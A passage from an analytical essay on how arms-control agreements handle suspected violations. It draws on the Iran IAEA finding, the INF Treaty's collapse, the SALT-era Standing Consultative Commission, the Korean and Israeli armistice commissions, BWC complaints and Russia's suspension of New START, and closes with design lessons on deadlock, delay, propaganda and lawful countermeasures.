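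In the recent case of Iran, the agency had been asking since 2019 about uranium traces at undeclared sites, and its board adopted five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by a vote of 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

The board did not find that Iran had diverted material to a weapon. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), bases the finding on Iran's failure to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. It separately records that the agency could not verify that no diversion had taken place. The board asked Iran to:

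- explain the uranium particles at two sites
- disclose where the missing material or contaminated equipment was
- hand over the information and documents that the agency needed
- give access to places and material, including for sampling

The notice describes the obligation, the conduct, the evidence and the remedy in detail, but its request for action "without delay" sets no date. The board also put off its report to the Security Council.

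DW reported that Iran responded at once by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its Fordow plant. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran later allowed inspectors some visits to undamaged sites but kept them out of the bombed ones.

The board deferred its report again in September 2025 and did not make one at its meetings in November 2025 or March 2026. In June 2026 it adopted another resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but again held back the report. By then the agency had been unable for a year to verify uranium that Iran had previously declared, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium. On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding, the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to make the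 report.

In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the resolution's four sponsors defended the delay, saying that the board had repeatedly given Iran time to change course but that this had not improved Iran's cooperation. This is weak evidence about patience in general because the parties were at war for part of that time, and nobody can tell how Iran would have responded to the same deadlines without the bombing.

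In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), mainly argued that non-compliance requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the IAEA has never verified any diversion. Najafi also argued that Iran could not safely admit inspectors during a war, and that the agency had withdrawn them for safety reasons. The statement cited the Vienna Convention's rules on impossibility of performance and changed circumstances.

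If the first argument were accepted, a state could easily defeat the system by blocking the inspections that might produce evidence for a finding. The second is stronger, but it only covers the period after the strikes began, and the June 2025 finding concerned failures going back to 2019. The board insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally.

A report to the Security Council does not guarantee a response. After the IAEA board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. China and Russia voted against the board's latest report and can veto any new measure, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The earlier sanctions had already returned in 2025 through a different process.

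### The INF Treaty dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the INF Treaty. Missiles for ships and aircraft remained legal, and the parties could test them on land from a fixed launcher. The American case centres on that exception.

According to Coats, Russia probably began secretly developing the 9M729, a ground-launched missile, by the mid-2000s. It first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then tested it from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 kilometres. By combining the two kinds of test, Russia developed a mobile ground-launched missile that could fly to a forbidden range.

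This helps explain why the accusation took so long. Rose Gottemoeller, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known about the Russian cruise missile tests since 2008 but had learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that the less straightforward violation may also partly explain why the Obama administration did not publish "smoking gun" evidence earlier.

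The dispute ran as follows, with most of the dates from the Congressional Research Service:

| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins the tests | |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration briefs Congress | About 3 years |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the issue privately with Russia | About 18 months |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly finds Russia in violation | 14 months |
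| November 2016 | The treaty's Special Verification Commission meets | 28 months |
| December 2017 | The commission meets again | 13 months |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave | 10 months |
| 4 December 2018 | The United States gives Russia 60 days to comply | 45 days |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives notice of withdrawal, and both sides suspend the treaty | 60 days |
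| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends | 6 months |

The treaty ended more than six years after the first private complaint, and its own deadline accounted for only the last six months of that time. Either party could convene the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's body for compliance questions, by asking, but the United States waited about three and a half years after its private complaint to do so.

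#### Accusation and denial

In July 2014 President Obama wrote to President Putin about the finding and proposed talks on how Russia could return to compliance. The public report did not name the missile or give the evidence. When the two sides met that September, Russia denied the charge, complained about the missing details and accused the United States of violations of its own.

Russia made three counter-charges:

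- American launchers for missile-defence interceptors in Romania, with more planned in Poland, could also fire banned cruise missiles.
- The United States used target missiles in its missile-defence tests that resembled banned missiles.
- American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile.

The United States denied all three charges. It argued, for example, that the treaty allowed the use of old rocket stages for research and that the targets had never carried weapons. The charge about the launchers was more serious. Topychkanov and colleagues cite at least one independent American expert who argued that the sites would violate the treaty if equipped with cruise missiles. The United States said it had explained its legal position in 2014. Ryabkov later complained in TASS's *Deputy FM* that Russia had received essentially no answer, and by then each government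 was accusing the other of failing to respond.

Gottemoeller argued in December 2015 that the accusations had at least constrained Russia, because deploying the missile would confirm the violation to the world. Russia reportedly deployed it a year later. Russia did not finish flight-testing the missile until 2015, so the accusations may not have delayed deployment at all.

Neither commission meeting made visible progress. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported that an American official publicly named the missile on 29 November 2017, just before the second meeting. Russia then acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but denied that it could fly to a banned range. Ryabkov described it as an upgrade of a legal missile and said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. Even if true, this would not settle the dispute,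 because the treaty banned missiles with a forbidden range *capability*, and the American charge rested on earlier tests.

Naming the missile did more to get Russia to discuss it than years of private disclosure had. The United States could have named it sooner, but that probably would not have resolved the dispute, because Russia never accepted the central charge.

#### The ultimatum and the exit

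In December 2017 the Trump administration also tried to put pressure on Russia by announcing economic measures against organisations involved in making the missile, and treaty-compliant research on an American equivalent. It would stop both if Russia complied.

On 20 October 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave, citing Russia's violation and China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover. The announcement seemed to surprise the NATO allies. They persuaded Washington to give Russia a last chance, according to Topychkanov and colleagues, and on 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and set the 60-day deadline.

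The allies had taken a long time to accept the charge. The United States briefed them in January 2014. In July 2018 they still said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". They did not state it as a conclusion until NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), issued on the day of Pompeo's ultimatum. The Netherlands had said the week before that it had independent confirmation.

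The ultimatum had a clear deadline, and American officials later specified that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. But Russia had little reason to think that complying would save the treaty, because Trump had already announced the withdrawal and nothing Russia did could resolve the complaint about China. An ultimatum works better if the accuser clearly wants the other side to meet it.

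Ryabkov told a Russian newspaper that Russia was strictly abiding by the treaty, according to MEMRI's *Deputy FM Ryabkov* (2018). In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and show that its range was legal if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The Americans refused. Eight days later, Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and the press, but American and NATO officials stayed away. A final round of talks in Beijing also failed, as The Moscow Times' *Russia's Deputy Foreign Minister Says 'No Progress' on INF Talks* reported.

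The American refusal was technically defensible, because viewing a canister on a stand reveals little about range. But an exchange of visits could have tested Russia's more credible counter-charge, and the United States would have lost little by trying one during the six-month notice period.

Russia may also have wanted the treaty to end. Its defence minister told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. The treaty allowed it to leave on six months' notice. Coats believed that Russia instead wanted to keep the United States bound while it quietly built its own force, which would be a clear example of silent defection.

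Three days after the treaty ended, Ryabkov repeated that Russia had not designed the 9M729 for the forbidden range or tested it at that range, according to Interfax's *Russia stayed committed to INF Treaty, never tested 9M729 on forbidden range*. The American account is more convincing because it is detailed and the Dutch confirmed it, but no neutral inspector examined the missile.

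## Referring the dispute to a committee or a mediator

If direct exchanges leave the accuser unsatisfied, many agreements let it take the question to a consultative commission, a standing body of the parties that discusses compliance questions, usually in private. Other agreements add neutral members or rely on an outsider to bring the parties together. Suppose that A and B had written a committee into their missile agreement before A photographed the shed. They would have had six choices to make:

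- Do only A and B sit on it, or does a neutral chair sit with them?
- Does it decide by consensus or by majority?
- Can it send people to the shed, or only discuss what each government chooses to tell it?
- Does it meet in private, and who may publish what it hears?
- Must it finish by a certain date?
- Must A go to the committee before it responds in any other way?

The choices of who sits on the committee, how it decides and whether referral is compulsory depend on one another. If only the accuser, A, and the accused, B, sit on the committee and they decide by consensus, B can block any finding against itself, so the committee is mainly a place for the parties to explain their conduct and concerns. A neutral chair with a vote makes a finding possible, but B then has to trust the chair. Compulsory referral protects B from a hasty withdrawal by A, but without a deadline it also lets B delay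 A's withdrawal even if B has violated the agreement.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two SALT I agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of their launchers for long-range missiles. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty called for a Standing Consultative Commission, and the governments set it up that December through a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972). The commission consisted of one delegation from each side and had no neutral members or inspectors. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side's commissioner could call an extra session.

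Its mandate, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), went well beyond complaints. The two sides could use the commission to:

- consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous"
- volunteer information to reassure each other
- discuss unintended interference with national technical means
- agree on how and when to dismantle weapons
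- consider changes in the strategic situation, amendments and further limits

The word "ambiguous" let a government ask about a strange silo without accusing the other side of cheating. In July 1974 the commission also completed detailed procedures for destroying launchers and notifying the other side, so each government could check the other's dismantling against a written list.

The commission's regulations required it to meet in private and to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told senators that privacy had made the exchanges unusually candid. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, said privacy let the two sides discuss an odd activity before outsiders concluded that the agreements were "coming unglued".

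Privacy had limits, however. The executive branch told several congressional committees about any understandings the commission reached. Graybeal also said the rule's negotiators had made clear that it gave neither commissioner a veto over what the American government published. When the United States released a paper on compliance in February 1978, the Soviet Union objected, but the commission continued its work.

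#### What it settled in the 1970s

By 1979 the United States had raised eight compliance questions and the Soviet Union six. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published a State Department account of all of them, including these five:

| Subject | Who raised it | The doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New silos at Soviet missile bases | United States | They might hold extra missiles | The United States concluded that they were launch-control centres and closed the question in 1977 |
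| SA-5 air-defence radar | United States | The Soviets might be testing it for missile defence | The Soviets denied it, and the activity stopped |
| Old Soviet launchers | United States | The Soviets had not dismantled 41 of them on time | The Soviets admitted the delay and finished by an agreed date |
| Radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | United States | It might amount to a new missile-defence test range | The sides agreed that the range already existed and clarified how to add others |
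| Shelters over American Minuteman silos | Soviet Union | They might hide the silos from satellites | The United States shrank the shelters in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |

In each of these cases the accused side either had an innocent explanation or could change its behaviour without giving up much. The United States always maintained that the shelters were lawful and only protected construction work from the weather. It gave them up anyway, without having to admit a violation. The Soviet Union acknowledged the late dismantling before the United States could raise it, then agreed to delay the sea trials of new missile submarines until the dismantling was finished.

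The process could still be slow. President Nixon raised the silos with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in June 1973, according to a Defense Department draft circulated with Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976). The United States brought them to the commission in January 1975 because it feared that the Soviets could later convert about 150 such silos to launch missiles. It closed the question two years later. About six years passed between the first Soviet diplomatic protest about the shelters and the end of their use.

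The commission could not supply a rule that the negotiators had failed to agree on. The Interim Agreement restricted "heavy" missiles without defining them. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviets rejected. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which had about 50 per cent more volume than the light missile it replaced. When the United States complained in 1975, Soviet officials replied that the agreement limited launchers and that the two sides had dealt with the matter in 1972. The commission set the question aside, and negotiators wrote a definition into the next treaty, SALT II, which the United States never ratified.

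The State Department also gave its account while the administration was trying to persuade the Senate to approve SALT II. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under President Reagan, argued that the earlier administration had resolved its concerns by accepting violations.

The radar case gives this criticism some support. The Americans last detected the suspicious activity in late February 1975, within weeks of raising it. But a government may also stop a test because it has learned what it wanted to know, and the 1976 draft left open the possibility that the Soviets had been collecting data for new missile defences. Nor did the end of this activity settle what the rule allowed. By early 1987 Reagan had concluded that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the ban on testing air-defence components for missile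 defence, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. The finding cited many incidents in which the Soviets had operated air-defence and missile-defence equipment together.

#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The early-warning radar that American satellites spotted in July 1983 near Krasnoyarsk, in the Soviet interior, was a much harder case because the only real remedy was to tear it down.

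That year General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. He asked the Soviet Union to stop building it until the two sides had resolved the dispute. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless", according to a secret American report that Gertz (1985) described in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*. Ellis rejected the Soviet explanation that the radar was for tracking objects in space, because it pointed the wrong way to follow the launch or landing of Soviet manned spacecraft and filled an obvious gap in Soviet early-warning coverage.

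The treaty exempted radars that track objects in space, so the dispute depended on the radar's purpose. Independent experts could get this wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) found the Soviet explanation "fairly credible" and suggested the radar would help target satellites. It argued that a radar so far inland was badly placed for early warning. Members of Congress who toured the site in 1987 also said it did not violate the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*.

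The Soviets chose Krasnoyarsk for practical reasons, according to two former Soviet arms-control experts whose account Michael Krepon relays in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for such a project. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred Krasnoyarsk because it was cheaper and they could use space tracking as a partly true cover story.

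Some Soviet officials knew that the American complaint was correct long before their government admitted it. The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote in a note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Six days earlier, a member of the House of Lords had asked what answer the Soviets had given in the commission. The minister said that the proceedings were confidential and that the Americans had received no satisfactory reply (Hansard, 1986). Confidentiality had helped the two governments clear up honest misunderstandings, but in this case it meant that the Soviet Union did not have to defend a false explanation in public.

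The Reagan administration had also lost faith in the commission. Perle called it a technical forum for ambiguities and said the problem was violations. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "an Orwellian memory hole". The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* alleged that Weinberger had ordered Ellis only to accuse the Soviets and never to explore questionable practices with them. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, likewise argues that Washington played down the commission from 1981 to 1985 and failed to use it to resolve disputes.

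This criticism explains only part of the failure. The commission could still do technical work when both sides wanted it, and in June 1985 it produced two understandings, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported. A friendlier American commissioner might have learned more about the radar, but the Soviet Union would still have had to demolish an enormous building and admit that it had misled the United States, and the commission had no power to make it do either.

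Pressure from outside the commission eventually had more effect. At a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988, the United States said that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible while the Soviet radar stood. It also considered declaring a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Soviet officials had looked for easier ways to resolve the dispute, proposing an international staff for the site and a space research centre. The Soviet paper *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* also made a counter-charge about an American radar in Greenland. American negotiators had instructions to reject any trade for the radars in Greenland and England. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, they wanted the Soviets to demolish the buildings and blow up the foundations.

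The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, and the radar was an obstacle. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would dismantle it. On 23 October Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled it. Katayev's note shows that at least one official knew the truth almost three years earlier.

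The Soviets never finished the radar, so six years of denial gave them no working early-warning station. The United States could watch the construction by satellite and had years to respond. Referring the dispute to a committee with no deadline would have been far more dangerous if the violation had been quick to complete or easy to hide.

### The Korean armistice

The Korean armistice shows how a two-sided committee fares when the parties remain enemies for decades. The United Nations Command, the American-led force defending South Korea, signed it with the North Korean and Chinese commanders on 27 July 1953, but South Korea did not sign. The preamble of *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) describes a complete end to hostilities, which is to last "until a final peaceful settlement is achieved" in the version in the American National Archives, *Agreement Concerning a Military Armistice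 in Korea*.

Under paragraph 62, the armistice terms remain in effect until the two sides expressly supersede them, either by agreed amendments or by a political settlement. The armistice has no expiry date and no clause that lets one side leave on notice. Unlike the 1918 armistice, it does not need repeated renewal, but a side that wants to leave has no lawful procedure to follow.

#### Two commissions

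The Korean Armistice Agreement created a Military Armistice Commission of ten officers, five from each side. The United Nations explained in 1953 that the commission's job was to supervise the armistice and settle violations. It had to settle them by negotiation, with no neutral chair to break a tie. Joint teams could investigate incidents in the demilitarized zone, the strip of land between the armies.

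A second body, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, watched for new weapons elsewhere in Korea. Under the agreement, each side could replace worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition one for one, but could not add to them. The commission was supposed to check this by stationing inspectors at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. The United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the other side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia.

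For the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea, "neutral" meant only that a country had not sent combat troops to the war. Poland and Czechoslovakia were Soviet allies, and the commission, with two members from each camp, tended to split evenly. Its inspectors also depended on their hosts for transport and access. The United Nations Command accused North Korea of bringing in modern combat aircraft while avoiding the inspected ports, and the commission could not settle the charge. In 1956 the Command made the inspectors leave their posts in the South, and inspection soon ended in the North as well.

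On 21 June 1957 the United Nations Command told the Military Armistice Commission that it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons. It said the suspension would last until the other side restored the military balance and showed it was willing to comply. It continued to observe the rest of the armistice. In January 1958 American nuclear-capable rockets and artillery arrived in South Korea.

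The complaint about aircraft was serious, but Washington also wanted to modernise its forces and hoped that nuclear weapons would make South Korea cheaper to defend. A neutral finding about the aircraft could have shown how far the response was justified, but by 1957 no inspectors were left at the ports who might have produced one.

#### Accusations without findings

The Military Armistice Commission continued to meet at the border village of Panmunjom. Over the following decades, each side accused the other of hundreds of thousands of violations and admitted almost none. The totals are a poor measure of how much cheating took place, because many charges concerned small matters, such as the weapons that guards carried in the demilitarized zone, and neither side lost anything by adding to its list.

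The commission's officers could still manage a crisis that both governments wanted to end, even though they could not agree on who had broken the rules. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were overseeing the trimming of a tree at Panmunjom. The United States sent bombers and troops as a show of force while a work party cut the tree down. North Korea then used the commission to deliver a message of regret from its leader, Kim Il Sung, and the two sides agreed to separate their guards. DMZ War's *Korean War Armistice Agreement* also credits the armistice with helping to resolve dangerous incidents.

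In 1991 the United Nations Command appointed a South Korean general as its senior member on the armistice commission, and North Korea stopped attending full meetings. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the commission in 1994, and China recalled its delegation later that year. North Korea also forced out the Czech members of the supervisory commission in 1993 and the Polish members in 1995.

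North Korea has repeatedly declared the armistice void or said it was no longer bound by the agreement, including in 2009 and March 2013. In 2013 a United Nations spokesman replied that neither side could dissolve the armistice alone, which is consistent with paragraph 62. The declarations have not restarted the war, probably because both sides have strong military reasons to avoid one. North Korea has faced few consequences for making them, and the other side has less reason to take each new one seriously.

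### The Mixed Armistice Commissions

Israel's 1949 armistice agreements with Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and Syria each created a Mixed Armistice Commission, with equal numbers of officers from the two sides and a chairman from the United Nations truce observers. The commissions aimed for unanimity but could decide by majority, so that the chairman's vote could break a deadlock between the parties. United Nations observers could visit the scene of an incident, question witnesses and examine tracks.

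These commissions could therefore reach findings that a party opposed. In October 1953, after Israeli troops killed dozens of civilians in the Jordanian-held village of Qibya, the Israeli-Jordanian commission condemned Israel.

The same system broke down a few months later. In March 1954 gunmen killed eleven people on an Israeli bus at Scorpion Pass, in the Negev desert. Israel asked the commission to condemn Jordan. The chairman, an American naval officer, abstained because the evidence did not show where the killers had come from. The motion failed, and Israel stopped attending the commission's meetings.

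The chairman's decision was reasonable on the evidence, but it shows the weakness of a casting vote. A side that expected to keep losing in the Mixed Armistice Commissions had a reason to leave, whereas each side in Korea could block a finding without leaving. Israel had already stopped attending regular meetings of the Syrian commission in 1951, during a dispute over a demilitarized zone. After invading Egypt in 1956, it declared its armistice with Egypt over, although the United Nations did not accept that one party could end it.

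### Good offices

A third party can help without deciding who is right. It offers good offices when it brings the parties together, carries messages or provides a place to meet. A mediator usually goes further and suggests terms. In the shed example, state C might invite officials from A and B to its capital, and a mediator might propose that one officer from C look inside while B covers its secret equipment. B could accept without conceding that A had any right to inspect.

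Under Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the parties to a dispute about how to interpret or apply the treaty must first consult each other and try to settle it quickly by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. They must keep the Executive Council informed. The Council may then offer its good offices, call on the parties to begin a procedure they have chosen, and recommend a time limit for it. The parties can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both consent.

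Referring a dispute to a committee or a mediator suits disagreements about meaning, such as whether certain equipment counts as production machinery. It is much weaker against a government that is hiding something, because that government can refuse the help or prolong the talks until the other side gives up. Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore leaves the rules on clarification and challenge inspection in force, so a state that suspects a violation can accept help with talks and still request an inspection.

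### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Under Article V, the parties must consult one another and cooperate to solve problems. Later review conferences agreed that any party could ask for a consultative meeting open to all the others. Article VI lets a party that finds a breach submit a complaint, with all possible evidence, to the United Nations Security Council. The other parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. A state can complain to the Council without first consulting under Article V.

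#### Cuba's complaint in 1997

Cuba was the first state to use the consultative meeting. On 21 October 1996 an American government aircraft flew south over Cuba, and the crew of a Cuban airliner saw it release a mist. In December Cuban authorities found an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that attacks crops, in Matanzas province. Cuba accused the United States of spraying the insects. The United States said the pilot had released smoke so that the airliner's crew could see the plane.

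The parties met in Geneva in August 1997 under a British chairman, who then collected written views from interested governments. Most of those that replied saw no proven link between the flight and the insects, though a few disagreed. In December the chairman reported that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made a definite conclusion impossible.

At the meeting, a small state got a hearing against a powerful one and received a detailed answer. But the meeting took place ten months after the flight and had no scientists of its own to send to Matanzas. An early sample of insects from several sites might have shown whether the outbreak began before the plane passed. Because of the delay, the charge could not be proved or completely dismissed.

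#### Russia's complaint in 2022

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that laboratories there were working on biological weapons with American support. In June it requested a consultative meeting, which took place in Geneva in August and September. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories did ordinary public-health work, and many governments found their answers convincing. The participants did not reach the consensus needed to adopt a conclusion about the charge.

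Russia treated the lack of a conclusion as proof that its questions were still open. In October it made the first complaint under Article VI and proposed that the Security Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no member had a veto.

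The result was reasonable given the evidence Russia had offered, but the procedure would work badly even with strong evidence, because each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. A state with convincing evidence of a biological weapons programme in one of those five countries would get a public hearing under Article VI and probably nothing more.

### Designing against deadlock, delay and propaganda

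The committees in these cases differed mainly in who sat on them and how they could reach a finding.

| Body | Members | How it decided | Who could establish facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | The two parties | Consensus | Each party, with its own intelligence |
| Korean Military Armistice Commission | The two sides | Consensus | Joint teams in the demilitarized zone |
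| Mixed Armistice Commissions | The two parties and a United Nations chairman | Majority, if unanimity failed | United Nations observers |
| Biological Weapons Convention consultative meeting | All parties that attend | Consensus | Nobody independent |

None of these bodies had to reach a finding by a fixed date.

#### Deadlock

A committee that needs the accused party's consent, such as the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission, will deadlock when that party is guilty and unwilling to stop. A neutral chair with a casting vote could break the deadlock, but the Israeli case suggests that governments may leave the committee once votes go against them.

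A less provocative remedy is to separate fact-finding from the decision on whether a violation occurred. Neutral technicians could report whether the shed contained missiles, and neither A nor B could block the report. The committee would still need consensus to declare a violation, but A could use the report to justify its next step, and other governments could judge whether that step was reasonable. The agreement should also name the technicians, or the method of choosing them, before any dispute begins, so that A and B don't end up arguing about who the technicians should be.

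Drafters can also prevent a deadlock from ending the process. If the committee has not agreed by its deadline, the question could move automatically to a mediator or a meeting of all the parties.

#### Delay that benefits the violator

A deadline limits how long a guilty party can prolong the talks. The Joint Commission of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, for example, had 15 days to resolve a complaint unless its members agreed to extend the time. The right length depends on how quickly the suspected activity could produce a lasting advantage. Six months of talks about a half-built radar would do little harm, but the same period would be too long if B could finish its extra missiles in three months.

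Drafters could also require the accused party to halt the disputed activity for, say, 60 days while the committee examined it. When Ellis asked the Soviet Union to stop building at Krasnoyarsk, Starodubov could refuse because the treaty imposed no duty to stop during a dispute. The accuser might abuse such a clause to interrupt lawful work, so the clause would need to limit how often a party could demand a halt and require that party to show some evidence first.

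Compulsory referral makes both rules more important. A deadline, with an exception for urgent danger, would let the committee slow down a hasty accuser without indefinitely preventing A from acting.

#### Propaganda

Public meetings tempt governments to speak to audiences at home. The armies at Panmunjom kept making charges that neither expected the other to admit, and Russia gained two international platforms for its claims about Ukraine. Private meetings reduce this temptation, and they worked well for the disputes over silos and shelters in the 1970s. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, however, privacy made it easier for the Soviet Union to keep up a false story.

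The parties could discuss a charge in private and then, after a fixed period, publish the question, the answer and any neutral findings, leaving out details that would expose intelligence sources. Graybeal recommended something similar in 1979. He wanted the commission's discussions to stay private while they were under way, but thought the governments should reconsider whether to publish the results.

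Requiring governments to submit their evidence in writing before a meeting would also help, because neutral experts could then identify unsupported claims. Drafters should keep the threshold for evidence low, because a state with a genuine suspicion may have limited evidence, such as a single photograph of a shed.

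## Responding without leaving: suspension, proportionate measures and automatic penalties

Suppose neutral technicians open B's shed and count 12 missiles above the limit. B promises to scrap them, then misses its own deadline twice. A is angry but does not want to leave, because B could build hundreds of missiles if the agreement ended. A can respond in several ways without leaving.

| Response | When it is lawful | How it can become an undeclared exit |
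|---|---|---|
| Added inspections | B consents, or the agreement lets A request them | A demands so much access that B refuses all of it |
| Withheld data | The agreement allows it, or it qualifies as a countermeasure | Both sides stop reporting, and neither can check the limits |
| Other countermeasures | B has broken an obligation, and A's answer is temporary and proportionate | A chooses measures that it cannot undo, or continues them after B complies |
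| Partial suspension | The agreement allows it, all parties consent, or A has a legal ground such as material breach | A suspends the verification, so nobody can check the rest |
| Full suspension | As for partial suspension | Nobody sets a date for resuming |
| Automatic penalty | The parties set it up in advance | B stops performing in reply, and the bargain collapses |

A can also do unfriendly things that break no promise, such as cancelling a state visit. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it needs no legal excuse.

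### What makes a countermeasure lawful

A countermeasure is an act that would normally violate an obligation but is lawful because it answers another state's violation. The International Law Commission listed the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty but largely reflect customary law. In the shed example, they work like this:

- B must actually have broken an obligation to A. If A is wrong about that, A becomes the violator.
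- A must first call on B to comply, tell B what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. It can take urgent steps to protect its rights before then.
- The aim must be to bring B back into compliance, and A must stop once B complies.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- A must still follow any dispute procedure that applies between the two states.

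Countermeasures cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

If B hides its missile counts, A can easily defend hiding its own. If B builds 12 missiles over the limit, A could match the violation by building 12 extra missiles too, but this is much harder to reverse and gives B a reason to keep its own. A sensible government will usually withhold information or access before it exceeds a weapons limit.

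Unlike suspension for breach under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a countermeasure does not require a material breach, so it suits smaller violations. The state taking the countermeasure also remains bound by its obligation and is only temporarily excused from performing it.

### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. As Johnson explains in *Sealing Pandora's Box*, it also capped launchers and bombers at 800, whether deployed or not. The two sides exchanged data twice a year and notified each other of changes to their forces, and each had to accept 18 inspections a year.

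Verification was already failing before Russia suspended the treaty. The two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In November 2022 Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission a day before it was due to start, because of a decision "at the political level", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*. The treaty required the two sides to hold the meeting within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia refused to reschedule it. Early in 2023 the US State Department found Russia non-compliant for missing the 45-day deadline and for misusing a provision that exempted sites from inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

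#### Russia's suspension and the American answer

On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia added that it was not withdrawing and would respect the caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The suspension took effect a week later.

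New START had a supreme-interests clause, which would have let Russia leave on three months' notice, but no clause on suspension. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who had worked on the treaty for the United States, stressed this omission, as the legal publication Lawfare notes. To justify suspending the treaty, Russia relied partly on the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental change of circumstances. The US State Department replied in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia still had to meet all its obligations under the treaty.

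The American position is the stronger one, even though the changed-circumstances rule allows suspension when a treaty says nothing about it. Russia would have struggled to meet the rule's strict conditions. Nuclear rivals signing an arms-control treaty can foresee hostility between them, and Russia itself had caused much of the change by invading Ukraine. The Convention also normally requires three months' notice, and Russia gave seven days.

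By suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing from it, Russia kept American inspectors out without taking the blame for ending it, and the United States remained under the caps.

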